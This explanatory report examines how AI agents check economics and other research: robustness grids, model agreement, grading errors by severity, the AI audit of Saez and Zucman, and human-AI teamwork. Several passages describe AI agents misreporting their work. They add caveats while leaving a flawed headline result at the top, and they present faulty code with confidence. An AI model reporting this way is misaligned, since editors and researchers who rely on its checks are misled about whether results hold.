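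The assessments cost $553 in total, with each paper costing between $28 and $96. The median cost per paper was $56, and the median agent time was 3.2 hours. For comparison, Gao and Xiao estimate that the 164-team experiment took about 27 person-years, though those teams were answering a different question.

In three of the ten papers, the validation agent rated the authors' main choice invalid. Paper A used control variables measured after the policy took effect, so the policy might have changed them. Without these controls, its typical estimate was about half the published one. Paper C studied a treatment that applied to whole areas but clustered its standard errors at a finer level. Correcting the clustering raised the p-value of its main result from below 0.001 to 0.150. Paper D relied on a subsample defined by a choice people made after the treatment.

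### Are the ratings right?

The validation agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. People reviewed the set-up before each run and checked the final reports, but they didn't change any of the agents' verdicts. Gao and Xiao compared the ratings only with those of two other AI models, and don't report asking specialists or the original authors to rate the options.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole assessment without seeing the first one. The two models agreed on 66% of the 334 options that Gao and Xiao could match. Agreement was 74% for options about statistical technique, such as which estimator to use, and 60% for options about what to measure and whom to include. Knowledge of the field matters most for these latter options, so specialists would probably dispute more of the assessments there.

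Gao and Xiao count six of the ten overall verdicts as agreeing. The other four papers gave these survival rates:

| Paper | Claude | GPT-5.6 Sol | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | Method for p-values |
| D, first outcome | 78% | 0% | Method for p-values |
| H | 0% | 38% | Method for p-values |
| I | 10% | 46% | GPT-5.6 Sol never listed a control that Claude put in every specification |

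The two models' numbers can differ widely even on papers counted as agreement. Paper J's conclusion survived in 47% of the specifications in Claude's grid and in none in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Gao and Xiao count this as agreement because both assessments cast doubt on the effect, though for different reasons.

Paper H shows why a rating can be hard to settle. Its treatment was randomly assigned, so one way to get a p-value is to redraw the assignment many times and count how often chance alone produces an estimate as large as the published one. This gives 0.229. The wild cluster bootstrap instead keeps the real assignment and simulates new outcomes for whole groups at a time, which gives a p-value below 0.05. Claude chose the first method and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the bootstrap. Gao and Xiao asked a third model, GPT-6 Astra, which also chose the bootstrap. The 0% survival rate for Paper H therefore depends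 on a method that only one of the three models chose.

The ratings are more convincing when there is a textbook answer. Most econometricians would agree that a study should normally cluster at the level at which the treatment was assigned, as in the training study, and the verdict on Paper C rests on this rule. All three models applied it to Paper B. The models have probably learned from the same econometrics articles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent specialists, but in this case the articles themselves are good evidence.

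Specialists would probably be more divided over Paper A. Using bad controls, meaning variables that the policy itself changed, is a well-known mistake, but someone has to judge whether the policy did change these variables. Part of the agents' evidence is that two of the controls jumped when the policy began, with p-values of 0.046 and 0.048. Both are just below 0.05, and when an analyst tests several variables, one or two may fall below that threshold by chance. A person who knew how the policy worked might defend the controls or reject them more firmly than the agents did.

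The test also can't show how often the validation agent wrongly condemns a good choice. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that ten papers are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Papers A, C and D may each contain a mistake, but an overly strict agent could have produced the same three ratings. Someone could check by giving specialists the same options without the agent's ratings and seeing how often they agreed with the agent and with one another.

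### From a long list to a short one

The brainstorming agent found between 10 and 28 choices per paper. Even if each had only two options, ten choices would give 1,024 specifications and 28 would give about 268 million. Somebody has to select which ones to run, and they can't select a choice that nobody listed. In Paper I, the treated and comparison groups were already on different trends before the treatment, and GPT-5.6 Sol never listed the control that allowed for this. Gao and Xiao found that when a model left out an important choice, the paper looked more robust than it otherwise would have. They recommend combining the lists of several models.

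The specifications can help with the selection. For each choice, Gao and Xiao calculate how much the survival rate differs between options. In the wage comparison with clustered standard errors, the result survives in both specifications that use all 40 comparison towns and in neither of the two that use only towns with similar earlier growth, a difference of 100 percentage points. It survives in one of two specifications whether or not the checker drops the top earners, so that choice doesn't affect the rate. Among the real papers with any surviving specifications, the most influential choice changed the rate by 15 to 93 percentage points.

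This ranking can reduce a long list to one or two questions for a specialist, but an option that changes the result a great deal may still be a bad choice. An example is comparing the programme towns with towns that had the programme earlier.

Bertran and colleagues suggest another way to find the choices that matter, which is to give many agents the published description of an analysis and see where their results diverge. They tried this with one human team's analysis of the red-card data. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, which suggests that the choices the team hadn't written down made little difference.

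The authors' own statements are also a good place to look for robustness checks. Gao and Xiao found that many of the most influential choices received little or no discussion in the papers. Five of the ten papers contained an explicit claim about a particular choice that the paper's own data didn't support. In one, the authors stated that clustering at the level of assignment didn't change their results, but every main result lost significance when the agents clustered that way. This finding is useful even to readers who don't accept the agents' ratings, because the authors had named the check themselves.

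Sometimes a single test reveals more than the whole grid. Paper J's 47% survival rate was among the highest of the ten. The agents then tested for an "effect" on the outcome before the supposed cause had happened, and found one in 90 of the 91 specifications that supported the paper's conclusion. Those specifications were probably picking up a difference that already existed between the groups. In Paper H, the agents redrew the random assignment with no effect built in, and the published method still produced an average estimate about four-fifths as large as the reported one.

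## Can agents tell a serious problem from a minor one?

Agents can sort serious problems from minor ones fairly well, but they misjudge too many for anyone to rely on their grading alone. In *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the same grade as human reviewers to 86% of the confirmed mistakes in a sample of published AI papers. However, it rated more than a quarter of the mistakes the reviewers considered serious as minor. Most other tests measure only whether a model can find an error. In October 2026 an anonymous auditor used agents to list 2,035 problems in the work of two well-known economists, and part of the dispute that followed was about how many were errors at all.

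### Three questions about a problem

People who call a problem serious may mean that it is real, that it changes the estimate or that it changes the claim. It helps to ask about each in turn:

1. Is there really a mistake?
2. Does the estimate change when someone fixes it, or makes the other choice?
3. Does that change what the authors may claim?

Suppose a checker finds a coding error in the training study. The economists' script should calculate the hourly wage by dividing weekly pay by weekly hours, but for 30 of the 4,000 workers it divides by 40 even though the survey recorded a different number of hours. The checker corrects the script, and the coefficient falls from 0.050 to 0.049. With a standard error of 0.020, the estimate is now 2.45 standard errors from zero instead of 2.5, and p is still about 0.01. The economists should correct their table, but they can still write that the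 programme raises wages by about 5%.

Now suppose she notices something that isn't a mistake. Of the 40 programme towns, 30 are small, with 10,000 workers each, and ten are large, with 100,000 each. The economists sampled 50 workers from every town, so their regression counts each town equally. In the small towns trained workers earn 8% more than comparable untrained workers, and in the large towns they earn 4% less. The average over towns is the published result:

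(30 × 8% + 10 × (−4%)) / 40 = 5%

But ten times as many people work in a large town as in a small one. If the checker counts each worker equally, the sign reverses:

(300,000 × 8% + 1,000,000 × (−4%)) / 1,300,000 = −1.2%

Both calculations are defensible, because the first describes the average town and the second the average worker. An estimate of −1.2% is too close to zero to show that the programme lowers wages. Still, the economists can no longer say without qualification that it raises wages.

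| | Wrong hours for 30 workers | Counting workers instead of towns |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a mistake? | Yes | No |
| Does the estimate change? | From 0.050 to 0.049 | From 0.050 to −0.012 |
| Does the claim change? | No | Yes, it holds only for the average town |

A simple count of errors would include the wrong hours but not the weighting. The 2024 counts of major and minor errors in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* have the same limit, because the wrong hours would have counted as major there.

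A checker can often tell whether there is a mistake by comparing the code with the paper. She has to rerun the analysis to find out whether the mistake changes the estimate, and today's agents do this well when the data and code are complete. Whether the mistake changes the paper's claim depends on how the claim is worded, what readers use the number for and what other studies have found.

### What the error-finding tests measure

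*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find errors that undermine a paper's main claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 rewrote passages in papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, so that a key claim no longer held. Filtering out trivial edits left 713 papers with one inserted error each. Five models then read the papers and ranked the passages they judged most likely to contain a major error.

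GPT-5 did best, listing the inserted error among its first ten passages in 39.1% of papers. The other four models did so in 19.8% to 35.2%. Every inserted error was fatal by design, so the test can't show whether a model can tell a fatal error from a harmless one, but the order of the passages gives a hint. GPT-5 listed the error among its first three passages in only 19.2% of papers, so in about half of the cases where it found the error, it ranked at least three other passages as more suspicious. Some of those passages may have contained mistakes that were already in the original papers.

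The wording of the request also affects how many errors a model finds. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 manuscripts submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference. In one type of error, the abstract gave a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results still gave 2.25. Two models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers, figures and text. With the ordinary request, neither model noticed any of the sentences in which Alharbi had reversed a trend. Both models are much older than the agents that now rerun code so well, so these rates probably understate what current agents can do.

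Bianchi and colleagues used a two-stage checker. One GPT-5 model looked for mistakes in a paper, such as wrong formulas, faulty calculations and contradictions between text and tables. A second GPT-5 model reviewed each reported mistake, threw out those it classified as false and marked the potentially serious ones. To measure how much the checker missed, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five papers they had written. To measure false alarms, they examined all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 published papers and confirmed 263.

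| | Errors inserted | Share found | False alarms | Does it test grading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713, all fatal to a claim | 39.1% (GPT-5, ten passages) | Not counted | No |
| Alharbi | 145 | 12.1%, or 22.2% when told to cross-check | Not counted | No |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 | 60.0% | 17% of reported mistakes | Yes |

The detection rates can't be used to rank the models, because the errors differ in difficulty. In the two tests that included GPT-5, it scored 39.1% and 60.0%. Some of the 90 mistakes, such as a wrong citation or a typo in a formula, took little expertise to spot.

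Errors in a mathematical argument can be much harder to find. Alexis Akira Toda, an economist at Emory University, asked several AI models to check four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that he had helped to identify or correct. According to his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), no model found a true error without substantial human guidance. ChatGPT Pro did best and occasionally constructed a counterexample or a corrected proof. Toda warns that the models may have seen some of the material in training, which would inflate even this result.

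### Grading the same mistakes

The 263 confirmed mistakes allow a direct comparison, because the checker and the human reviewers both graded them. A mistake counted as "substantive" if it could change some of the paper's results, alter their interpretation or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. Bianchi and colleagues report that the checker marked 76 mistakes as substantive, the reviewers marked 86, and 62 were on both lists. The rest of the table follows from those numbers:

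| | People: substantive | People: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker: substantive | 62 | 14 | 76 |
| Checker: minor | 24 | 163 | 187 |
| Total | 86 | 177 | 263 |

The checker and the reviewers agreed on 225 (62 + 163) of the 263 mistakes, or 86%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that called every mistake minor would have agreed with the reviewers on 67%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.66 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the checker was clearly doing more than guessing.

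But an editor who read only the mistakes that the checker marked as substantive would miss 24 of the 86 that people considered serious. She would also miss serious mistakes that the checker never found. If it finds 60% of serious mistakes, as it did with the inserted ones, and marks 72% of those as substantive, only about 43% will reach her. This estimate is rough because inserted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

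The checker and the human reviewer also rated problems as more serious than they were. One of the papers described a data set as having 30 million pairs of text when it had about 0.3 million. They both marked the error as substantive because it could mislead readers. But correcting the description wouldn't change any of the paper's results, so a reader who wants to know whether the main finding holds could leave it for later.

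The human reviewers were the researchers themselves, who had an interest in the checker's success. But they graded 38 of the 263 mistakes differently from the checker, which suggests that they didn't simply accept its grades. They had also chosen only papers in which the checker had marked at least one mistake as substantive. The papers were all about AI, and most of the mistakes were in formulas and mathematics. None of these tests compares how an agent and a specialist grade errors in the data or code of a social science paper.

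An agent with access to the code should do better. The GPT-5 checker read only the paper, so it had to guess whether a mistake would change the results, but it proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the identified mistakes. In the training study, an agent that had found the wrong hours could make the fix, rerun the regression and report that the coefficient falls to 0.049.

Grading issues by severity matters more as the lists of issues get longer. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, an article from *The Economist*, describes a check of 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in the first nine months of 2026. Refine, a company that sells research checking, ran several AI models on the papers, and a person then looked over the results for serious errors. The check produced 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. An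 editor who received such a list for every paper would have to read about 42 issues each time, and nine out of ten lists would contain no grave error.

The same article reports a much higher rate for papers written by AI. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich runs a project in which agents write economics papers, and an AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 papers. The article cautions against comparing the two figures directly. The AI verifier may well have had a lower threshold for "severe" than the person who looked over Refine's results had for "grave".

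### Rating a whole paper

A reviewer also has to decide how much a paper's weaknesses matter taken together. Alharbi's two models were very poor at this. Alharbi had grouped the manuscripts by their human reviewers' scores, so the human averages were bound to differ. They were 3.4 out of 10 for the clearly rejected manuscripts, 5.4 for the borderline ones and 6.8 for the clearly accepted ones. When the models read only the text, their averages were between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group.

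In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), newer models came much closer to specialists. A team based mainly at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg collected 24 papers relevant to whether a virus similar to one that causes breast tumours in mice causes breast cancer in people. Three experts read each paper and answered a long questionnaire that included ratings from 1 to 5 for the paper's reliability and the strength of its evidence. Four models answered the same questions.

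The team then tested whether adding a model to the three experts changed how well the group agreed. Adding GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano made no measurable difference overall, so the two models' answers resembled those of another expert. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave considerably higher ratings than the experts. The test covered only 24 papers, so it could have missed a modest difference between GPT-5 and the experts.

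The models were weaker at explaining what was wrong with a paper. When asked about its methods and limitations, they often left out the sample size, and they were less likely than the experts to mention possible errors or missing information. Different models also tended to leave out the same points. A model can therefore give a paper the same 2 out of 5 as an expert but miss the flaw that led the expert to that score, and an editor needs to know about the flaw.

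### The audit of Saez and Zucman

Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists at the University of California, Berkeley, are known for estimating how much income and wealth belongs to the richest Americans, and have used their estimates to argue for higher taxes on the rich. The economist Tyler Cowen publicised an AI audit of 138 of their papers in *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (2026). The piece appeared on 28 October 2026, six days before Californians voted on a tax on billionaires' wealth. Cowen credited the audit to an anonymous reader of his blog.

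According to the audit's website, also called *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each examined every paper without seeing the other's work. They recalculated the main numbers from the authors' files, checked whether cited sources supported the paper's claims, and questioned its assumptions. A third agent then tried to refute each reported problem, looked for problems that both had missed, and graded those that remained. A major problem materially changes a core number. A moderate problem affects a secondary result or modestly changes a core one. A minor problem is a slip in presentation or arithmetic.

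The audit reported 2,035 problems, 147 of them major, and 69% of the papers had at least one major problem. Cowen called for a "radical revaluation" of the work and of the policy arguments based on it. Roger Pielke, who writes about science policy, gave more detail in his newsletter the following week. The auditor had divided the 147 major problems into 53 defects and 94 contested choices, and concluded that none of the findings overturned a paper's core result outright. The auditor wrote that "the direction of the main results generally survives, while headline magnitudes often do not".

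By the auditor's own count, 64% of the major problems are choices that economists dispute. Like the decision whether to count towns or workers, these choices can matter more than a coding error, but they don't show that anyone made a mistake. Examples from the website show how much the problems differ.

One audit finding concerns a 2026 paper by Tippet and Zucman on a proposed British tax for people worth more than £100 million. Each household would pay the difference between 2% of its wealth and the income tax it already pays. According to the audit, the paper assumes that all these households already pay income tax equal to 0.2% of their wealth, but the study it cites assumes 1.2% for those worth between £100 million and £1 billion. At the cited study's rate, a household worth £500 million would owe £4 million in new tax (0.8% of its wealth) instead of £9 million (1.8%). The auditor calculates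 that total revenue would fall from about £10 billion to about £8 billion. Anyone can check the 1.2% rate by opening the cited study. Whether the lower revenue weakens the case for the tax depends on how much its supporters need to raise.

Another concerns who pays corporate tax. Saez and Zucman count all of it as paid by the companies' shareholders, while government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of it. According to the audit, the tax rate of the top 1% has fallen a lot since 1950 under either assumption, but by 8 to 10 percentage points under the agencies' rules instead of 13. The third agent graded this as moderate. Rereading the code can't settle it, because economists have long disagreed about who bears the tax.

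In a third case, the estimate may be right but the claim too strong. Zucman and co-authors found that a link between getting rich and sending money to tax havens disappeared after 2013. According to the audit, the paper never tests whether the difference between the two periods is larger than chance could produce, and its own numbers suggest it isn't. If so, no number in the paper has to change, but Zucman and his co-authors can't be sure that the link changed after 2013. The third agent graded this problem as major, although the website defines a major problem as one that changes a core number.

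The audit's most damaging figure may be that 97% of the major and moderate problems with a clear direction made the paper's claim look stronger than it should. The website lists 703 such problems and only 19 that made the claim look weaker. The authors' choices may have tended to favour their conclusions, but the grading instructions could also contribute to the imbalance. The third agent graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's main claim, and a mistake that hides part of an effect doesn't undermine the claim. In the training study, correcting the two mislabelled towns raises the coefficient from 0.050 to 0.052, so an agent with these instructions would probably grade that error as minor, which would exclude it from these counts. Running the same audit on other economists' papers would help to show how much of the imbalance comes from the instructions.

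Pielke reports that Zucman, replying on X, called the audit an "AI hit job" and pointed to its timing before the California vote. According to *Proposición 40*, an opinion column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, Zucman also objected that many of the "errors" were methodological choices, that other economists had discussed the papers, and that later research had improved on them. His objection about choices fits the auditor's own figure of 94, but it can't settle whether the 53 alleged defects are real, because someone has to check each of those individually.

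Outsiders can't easily do that checking in full because, as Pielke notes, the auditor published the findings but not the underlying code or data. *Proposición 40* mentions that the Harvard economist Jason Furman used AI to argue that the audit was itself biased, but the column gives no details of his method. Specialists can still check a particular claim against the original papers, as with the assumption about British income tax.

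### Recognising a problem without acting on it

An agent may notice a serious problem and still treat it as minor. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both papers the agents produced.

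In the AI as Normal Technology essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers describe what went wrong. The agents used AI tools to review their own drafts, and these reviews raised many of the objections that the experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings, but neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first day. Both stopped hours before the deadline with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent, so they weren't short of resources.

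The same habit would be harmful in a check of the training study. Suppose an agent reproduces the coefficient of 0.050, and a reviewer of its draft report objects that the standard errors don't allow for clustering by town. The agent could add a sentence near the end that "standard errors may be too small" and leave "the result holds, p = 0.01" at the top. A reader wouldn't learn that clustering raises p to 0.10, which makes the result no longer significant. The agent could have found the new p-value by changing one line of code.

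Two papers are very little evidence, and Kirgis and colleagues point out other limits. The experts knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon automate research, though they recruited collaborators who didn't all share that view. Those collaborators disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had committed too early. The agents were defending their own work, and might be more willing to draw conclusions from a flaw in someone else's work.

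Agents also have trouble judging their own code. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a 2026 field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight projects, mostly in biology, in which agents repaired or rewrote scientific programs. Many of the new programs were much faster, one of them more than 60 times faster. But the agents couldn't reliably tell whether their work was scientifically correct, and they often presented faulty code with full confidence.

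One of the projects was a new version of bayesm, a statistics package. In one method, the agent had made the program use 1 divided by the intended value of a control parameter. A separate bug in the calculation got through earlier tests that compared the new program's results with the old one's. The researchers found it only when they ran the program on thousands of artificial data sets with known answers. Another method gave plausible results overall even though the agent had scaled a correction factor wrongly.

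Both failed methods produced output that looked reasonable, so an agent that judges whether an error matters by how plausible the results look would have passed them. Close agreement between two programs can also mislead. In another project, an agent wrote a new version of a program that matches pieces of genetic code, called reads, to their place in the genome. The new version gave the same result as the original for 99.815% of single reads, so it differed on about 19 in every 10,000. Whether those 19 matter depends on where in the genome they fall and what the biologist is looking for.

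The field report relies on the recollections of people who worked on the projects, and it stresses that the eight cases aren't representative. OpenAI sells coding agents, so it had little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses. Philip Ewels, who led one of the projects, called the agents "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss". He never let the models judge the accuracy of their own work.

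### Experts disagree too

Experts don't share a standard for judging problems in research, so it would be unfair to expect agents to match one. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, the three experts each gave a different answer about the adequacy of the sample for six of the 24 papers, and a different reliability rating for five. When they described a study's limitations in their own words, their answers overlapped only slightly, because each had noticed different problems.

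*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* nevertheless describes agreement on the multiple-choice questions as strong, because at least two of the three experts chose the same answer 92% of the time. But if three people chose at random among three options, at least two would match 78% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that allows for chance, was only 0.34 for these questions, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper argues that alpha is misleading with so few raters, because one different answer has a large effect. Both the 92% and the 0.34 are compatible with experts who usually agree on the general picture but often differ on the details. The experts directly contradicted each other on only four of 336 answers, for example when one concluded that a finding supported a link between the virus and cancer and another concluded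 that it refuted the link.

Human reviewers also miss serious errors. Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which expert reviewers overlooked major errors and recommended the papers for publication. Pielke summarises a comparison by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard in which former journal editors, without knowing which review was which, preferred an AI review to a strong human one in 26 of 30 cases. The AI reviews also contained substantially fewer incorrect claims. The comparison suggests that ordinary peer review is a low standard for agents to meet, but it doesn't show that the AI was better at picking out the problems that mattered, because editors may prefer a review for its clarity or thoroughness.

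The disagreement between experts is a good reason not to treat any single grade as correct, whether it comes from a person or a model. It is a weaker argument for replacing experts with agents, because three experts who notice different limitations give an editor a longer and more useful list than any one of them would. The four models in the cancer study gave more similar answers than the experts did, so a second model would probably have added less than a second expert. Models do sometimes disagree, as Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol did when they rated the validity of analysis choices.

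Experts also have less to disagree about once someone has rerun the analysis. Two economists may disagree about whether the wrong hours in the training study are a serious error if neither knows how much they affect the result. When an agent reports that correcting the hours moves the coefficient from 0.050 to 0.049, they will probably agree that the claim stands. They may still disagree after seeing the −1.2% result from counting workers instead of towns, because they have to decide whether the paper's claim was about towns or workers.

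## Does a person working with an AI check better than either alone?

On average, across hundreds of experiments on many kinds of work, a person working with an AI does better than the same person alone but worse than the better of the two alone. There is less evidence on checking published research, and it is less encouraging. In the 2024 experiment with 103 teams, researchers with ChatGPT found fewer major errors than researchers without it. One plausible reason is that people tend to look where the AI points, though chance may explain part of the gap.

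### Two standards for a pair

Suppose a journal tests three ways of checking papers. A person alone finds 50% of the errors, an AI alone finds 70%, and the person using the AI finds 60%. Researchers call it "augmentation" when the pair beats the person alone, and "synergy" or "complementarity" when the pair beats whichever of the two does better alone. This pair achieves augmentation but not synergy, because the AI alone finds more errors.

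The first standard suits someone who has to do the check anyway and is deciding whether to use an AI. An editor deciding whether to pay for a person needs the second. The two standards are the same when the person is the better checker, as in 2024, when human-only teams did far better than AI-led ones. The AI-assisted teams didn't significantly beat the human-only teams on any of the main measures.

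### Errors that both miss

If a person and an AI each find 60% of the errors in a paper, the number they find together depends on whether they miss the same ones. Out of 100 errors, the person finds 60 and misses 40:

| How their misses overlap | Errors the AI finds among the person's 40 misses | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24 | 84% |
| Partly the same | 12 | 72% |
| Identical | 0 | 60% |

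The AI finds 60 errors in every row. In the last row they are the same 60 that the person found, so the journal learns nothing new from the second check. The table also assumes that the person and the AI work separately, and that someone then combines their lists and removes the false alarms from both.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, measured how much human and AI peer reviews overlap. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. One AI reviewer made about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, and a second human reviewer made about 26%. By this measure, an AI reviewer overlaps with a human reviewer about as much as another human does. About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct.

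Further AI reviewers add less. Three of them, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, together made 46% of a human reviewer's points. At 27% each, they would have covered 61% (1 − 0.73³) if they had chosen their points independently. Some of the shortfall may arise because certain weaknesses are easier for anyone to notice.

Kim and colleagues also compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs when both reviews were by AIs, and in 3% when both were by humans. This measure exaggerates the difference, because the AI reviewers could list at most five points each while the average human review had about nine. Two reviewers who make the same four points match on 4 of 16 pairs (25%), while two who make the same nine points match on 9 of 81 (11%).

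Nobody in the study worked with an AI, so it shows only that pooling the criticisms from separate reviews by a person and an AI could help a good deal. When the two work together, the AI can also change what the person finds.

### Why did the AI-assisted teams find fewer major errors?

In the 2024 experiment, AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams, even though they were free to ignore ChatGPT. If they had checked the paper in their usual way and then added whatever ChatGPT found, they should have done at least as well.

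Part of the gap may be due to chance or to the AI-assisted teams having less coding experience. But the adjusted difference is large (p = 0.006), so it makes sense to look for other causes too.

The best-known possible explanation is over-reliance, which means trusting an AI where it is wrong or weak. A checker can over-rely on an AI by accepting a problem that isn't real, or by assuming there are no problems because the AI didn't flag any. Accepting false problems would have produced extra false alarms, but the AI-assisted teams reported, if anything, fewer than the human-only teams. If they did over-rely on ChatGPT, it was probably by not looking for problems it hadn't mentioned.

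*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* includes an exploratory comparison of AI-assisted teams above and below the median number of prompts. The teams that sent fewer prompts found fewer errors, both major and minor, and were less likely to reproduce the results. If writing prompts had distracted teams from checking the paper, one would expect the opposite. However, none of the differences is significant at the 5% level, and teams that worked harder would have sent more prompts and found more errors.

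The organisers also compared teams by their experience with AI. The more experienced AI-assisted teams found their first errors faster (p = 0.067 and 0.070 for the two kinds of error). They also seemed faster than the human-only teams and found more minor errors, though these differences could easily be chance. The less experienced teams tended to send more prompts (p = 0.307), which is hard to reconcile with the other comparison, in which teams that sent more prompts tended to find more errors. These comparisons divide only 35 AI-assisted teams, so they provide little evidence about how people should use an AI.

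In April 2025 the organisers held six one-hour focus groups with 25 participants, 11 of them from AI-assisted teams. Those 11 said they gave ChatGPT small tasks, such as finding files and writing routine code, while keeping control of the ideas. They also said that detecting subtle errors took human expertise. They don't seem to have handed over their judgement to ChatGPT. But everyone in the groups already knew the main results, so it is unsurprising that the human-only participants thought they had been best at finding major errors. The AI-assisted participants also said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the recorded times don't support this.

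A team that hands even small tasks to an AI could miss some errors. In the training study, someone who looks through the scripts to find the one that creates the wage variable may notice along the way that two programme towns have the wrong label. If she asks ChatGPT instead, she gets the answer at once without reading the other scripts. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't record what people read. The organisers have published the ChatGPT conversations, which show what the teams asked about.

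Brodeur and colleagues also raise the possibility that motivation explains part of the gap. Researchers who knew they were in the human-only arm may have tried harder because their professional skill was on display, while those with ChatGPT may have felt that it shared the responsibility. The same thing could happen at a journal.

### People look where the AI points

A smaller experiment tested more directly how an AI's review affects people's attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 software developers to review three short programs each, though some completed fewer. The researchers had planted problems in the programs, from duplicated code to faulty logic. Developers reviewed one program without help and another starting from a review by GPT-4. For a third, the starting review pointed out every planted problem, and the researchers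 presented it as the work of an AI.

The developers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 listed. Those who started from a review mostly commented on the places it mentioned, while those who worked alone commented on widely varying parts of the code. The developers who had a review reported more low-severity problems than those who worked alone, but no more high-severity ones.

This resembles the 2024 pattern, in which AI-assisted teams found somewhat more minor errors and fewer major ones, though the developers with GPT-4's review found no fewer serious problems than the others. But if an AI mostly points to small problems, and people search near the places it mentions, serious problems elsewhere will get less attention. According to *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), AI code reviewers still comment too much on style and too little on correctness. That paper presents a new tool, so it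 may be biased against the existing ones.

In the training study, an AI might report that the script for calculating wages uses the wrong hours for 30 workers. The checker opens the script, confirms the mistake and fixes it. She now has an error to report and feels the check is going well, but she hasn't opened the file that lists which towns had the programme.

### The average over hundreds of experiments

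The usual starting point for the wider evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. It compared people, AI systems and the two together, using 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan's article on the work. The same researchers now use agents to search for new experiments and update the analysis. The first results appear in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers generative AI, while most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were of older kinds.

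Both analyses express differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

| Human-AI pair compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average pair does better than about 70% of people working alone. So pairs easily meet the first standard but fail the second. The two analyses agree even though they share almost no experiments and the technology changed greatly between them.

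The second row is less certain than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis include a measurement of the AI alone. The standard is also slightly unfair to the pair, because picking the higher of two noisy scores afterwards tends to select one raised by chance. Results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one task. Agents also did the searching and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

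In a 2024 meta-analysis, the answer depended on the kind of task. On decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of answers, a person working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended, the pair did slightly better (g = 0.19). The gain on creation tasks is based on 34 results and isn't significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is significant.

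Checking a paper involves both decision and creation tasks. Deciding whether a reported error is real is a decision task, while proposing robustness checks is closer to a creation task. This evidence suggests that AI would help a person more with proposing additional robustness checks than with judging whether alleged errors are real. The 2024 experiment could not test this because its standard for robustness checks was too low.

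Experiments with people and newer AI agents often leave out the comparison needed to show whether the two together check better than either alone. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out social science studies from research question to finished paper. When the model worked without human approval and wrote its own analysis code, 72% of runs had a critical failure, such as a conclusion that contradicted the regression. The rate fell to 16% when fixed programs did the calculations and people had to approve the question, the method and the final paper.

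People probably account for some of the improvement, because a further 80 runs suggested that their approval and the fixed programs each helped separately. But people could also stop a flawed study before it became a paper, which the unsupervised system couldn't do. The experiment shows that the AI did better with people, but no group of researchers did the same work without AI, so we can't tell whether the AI helped them.

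### What changes the result

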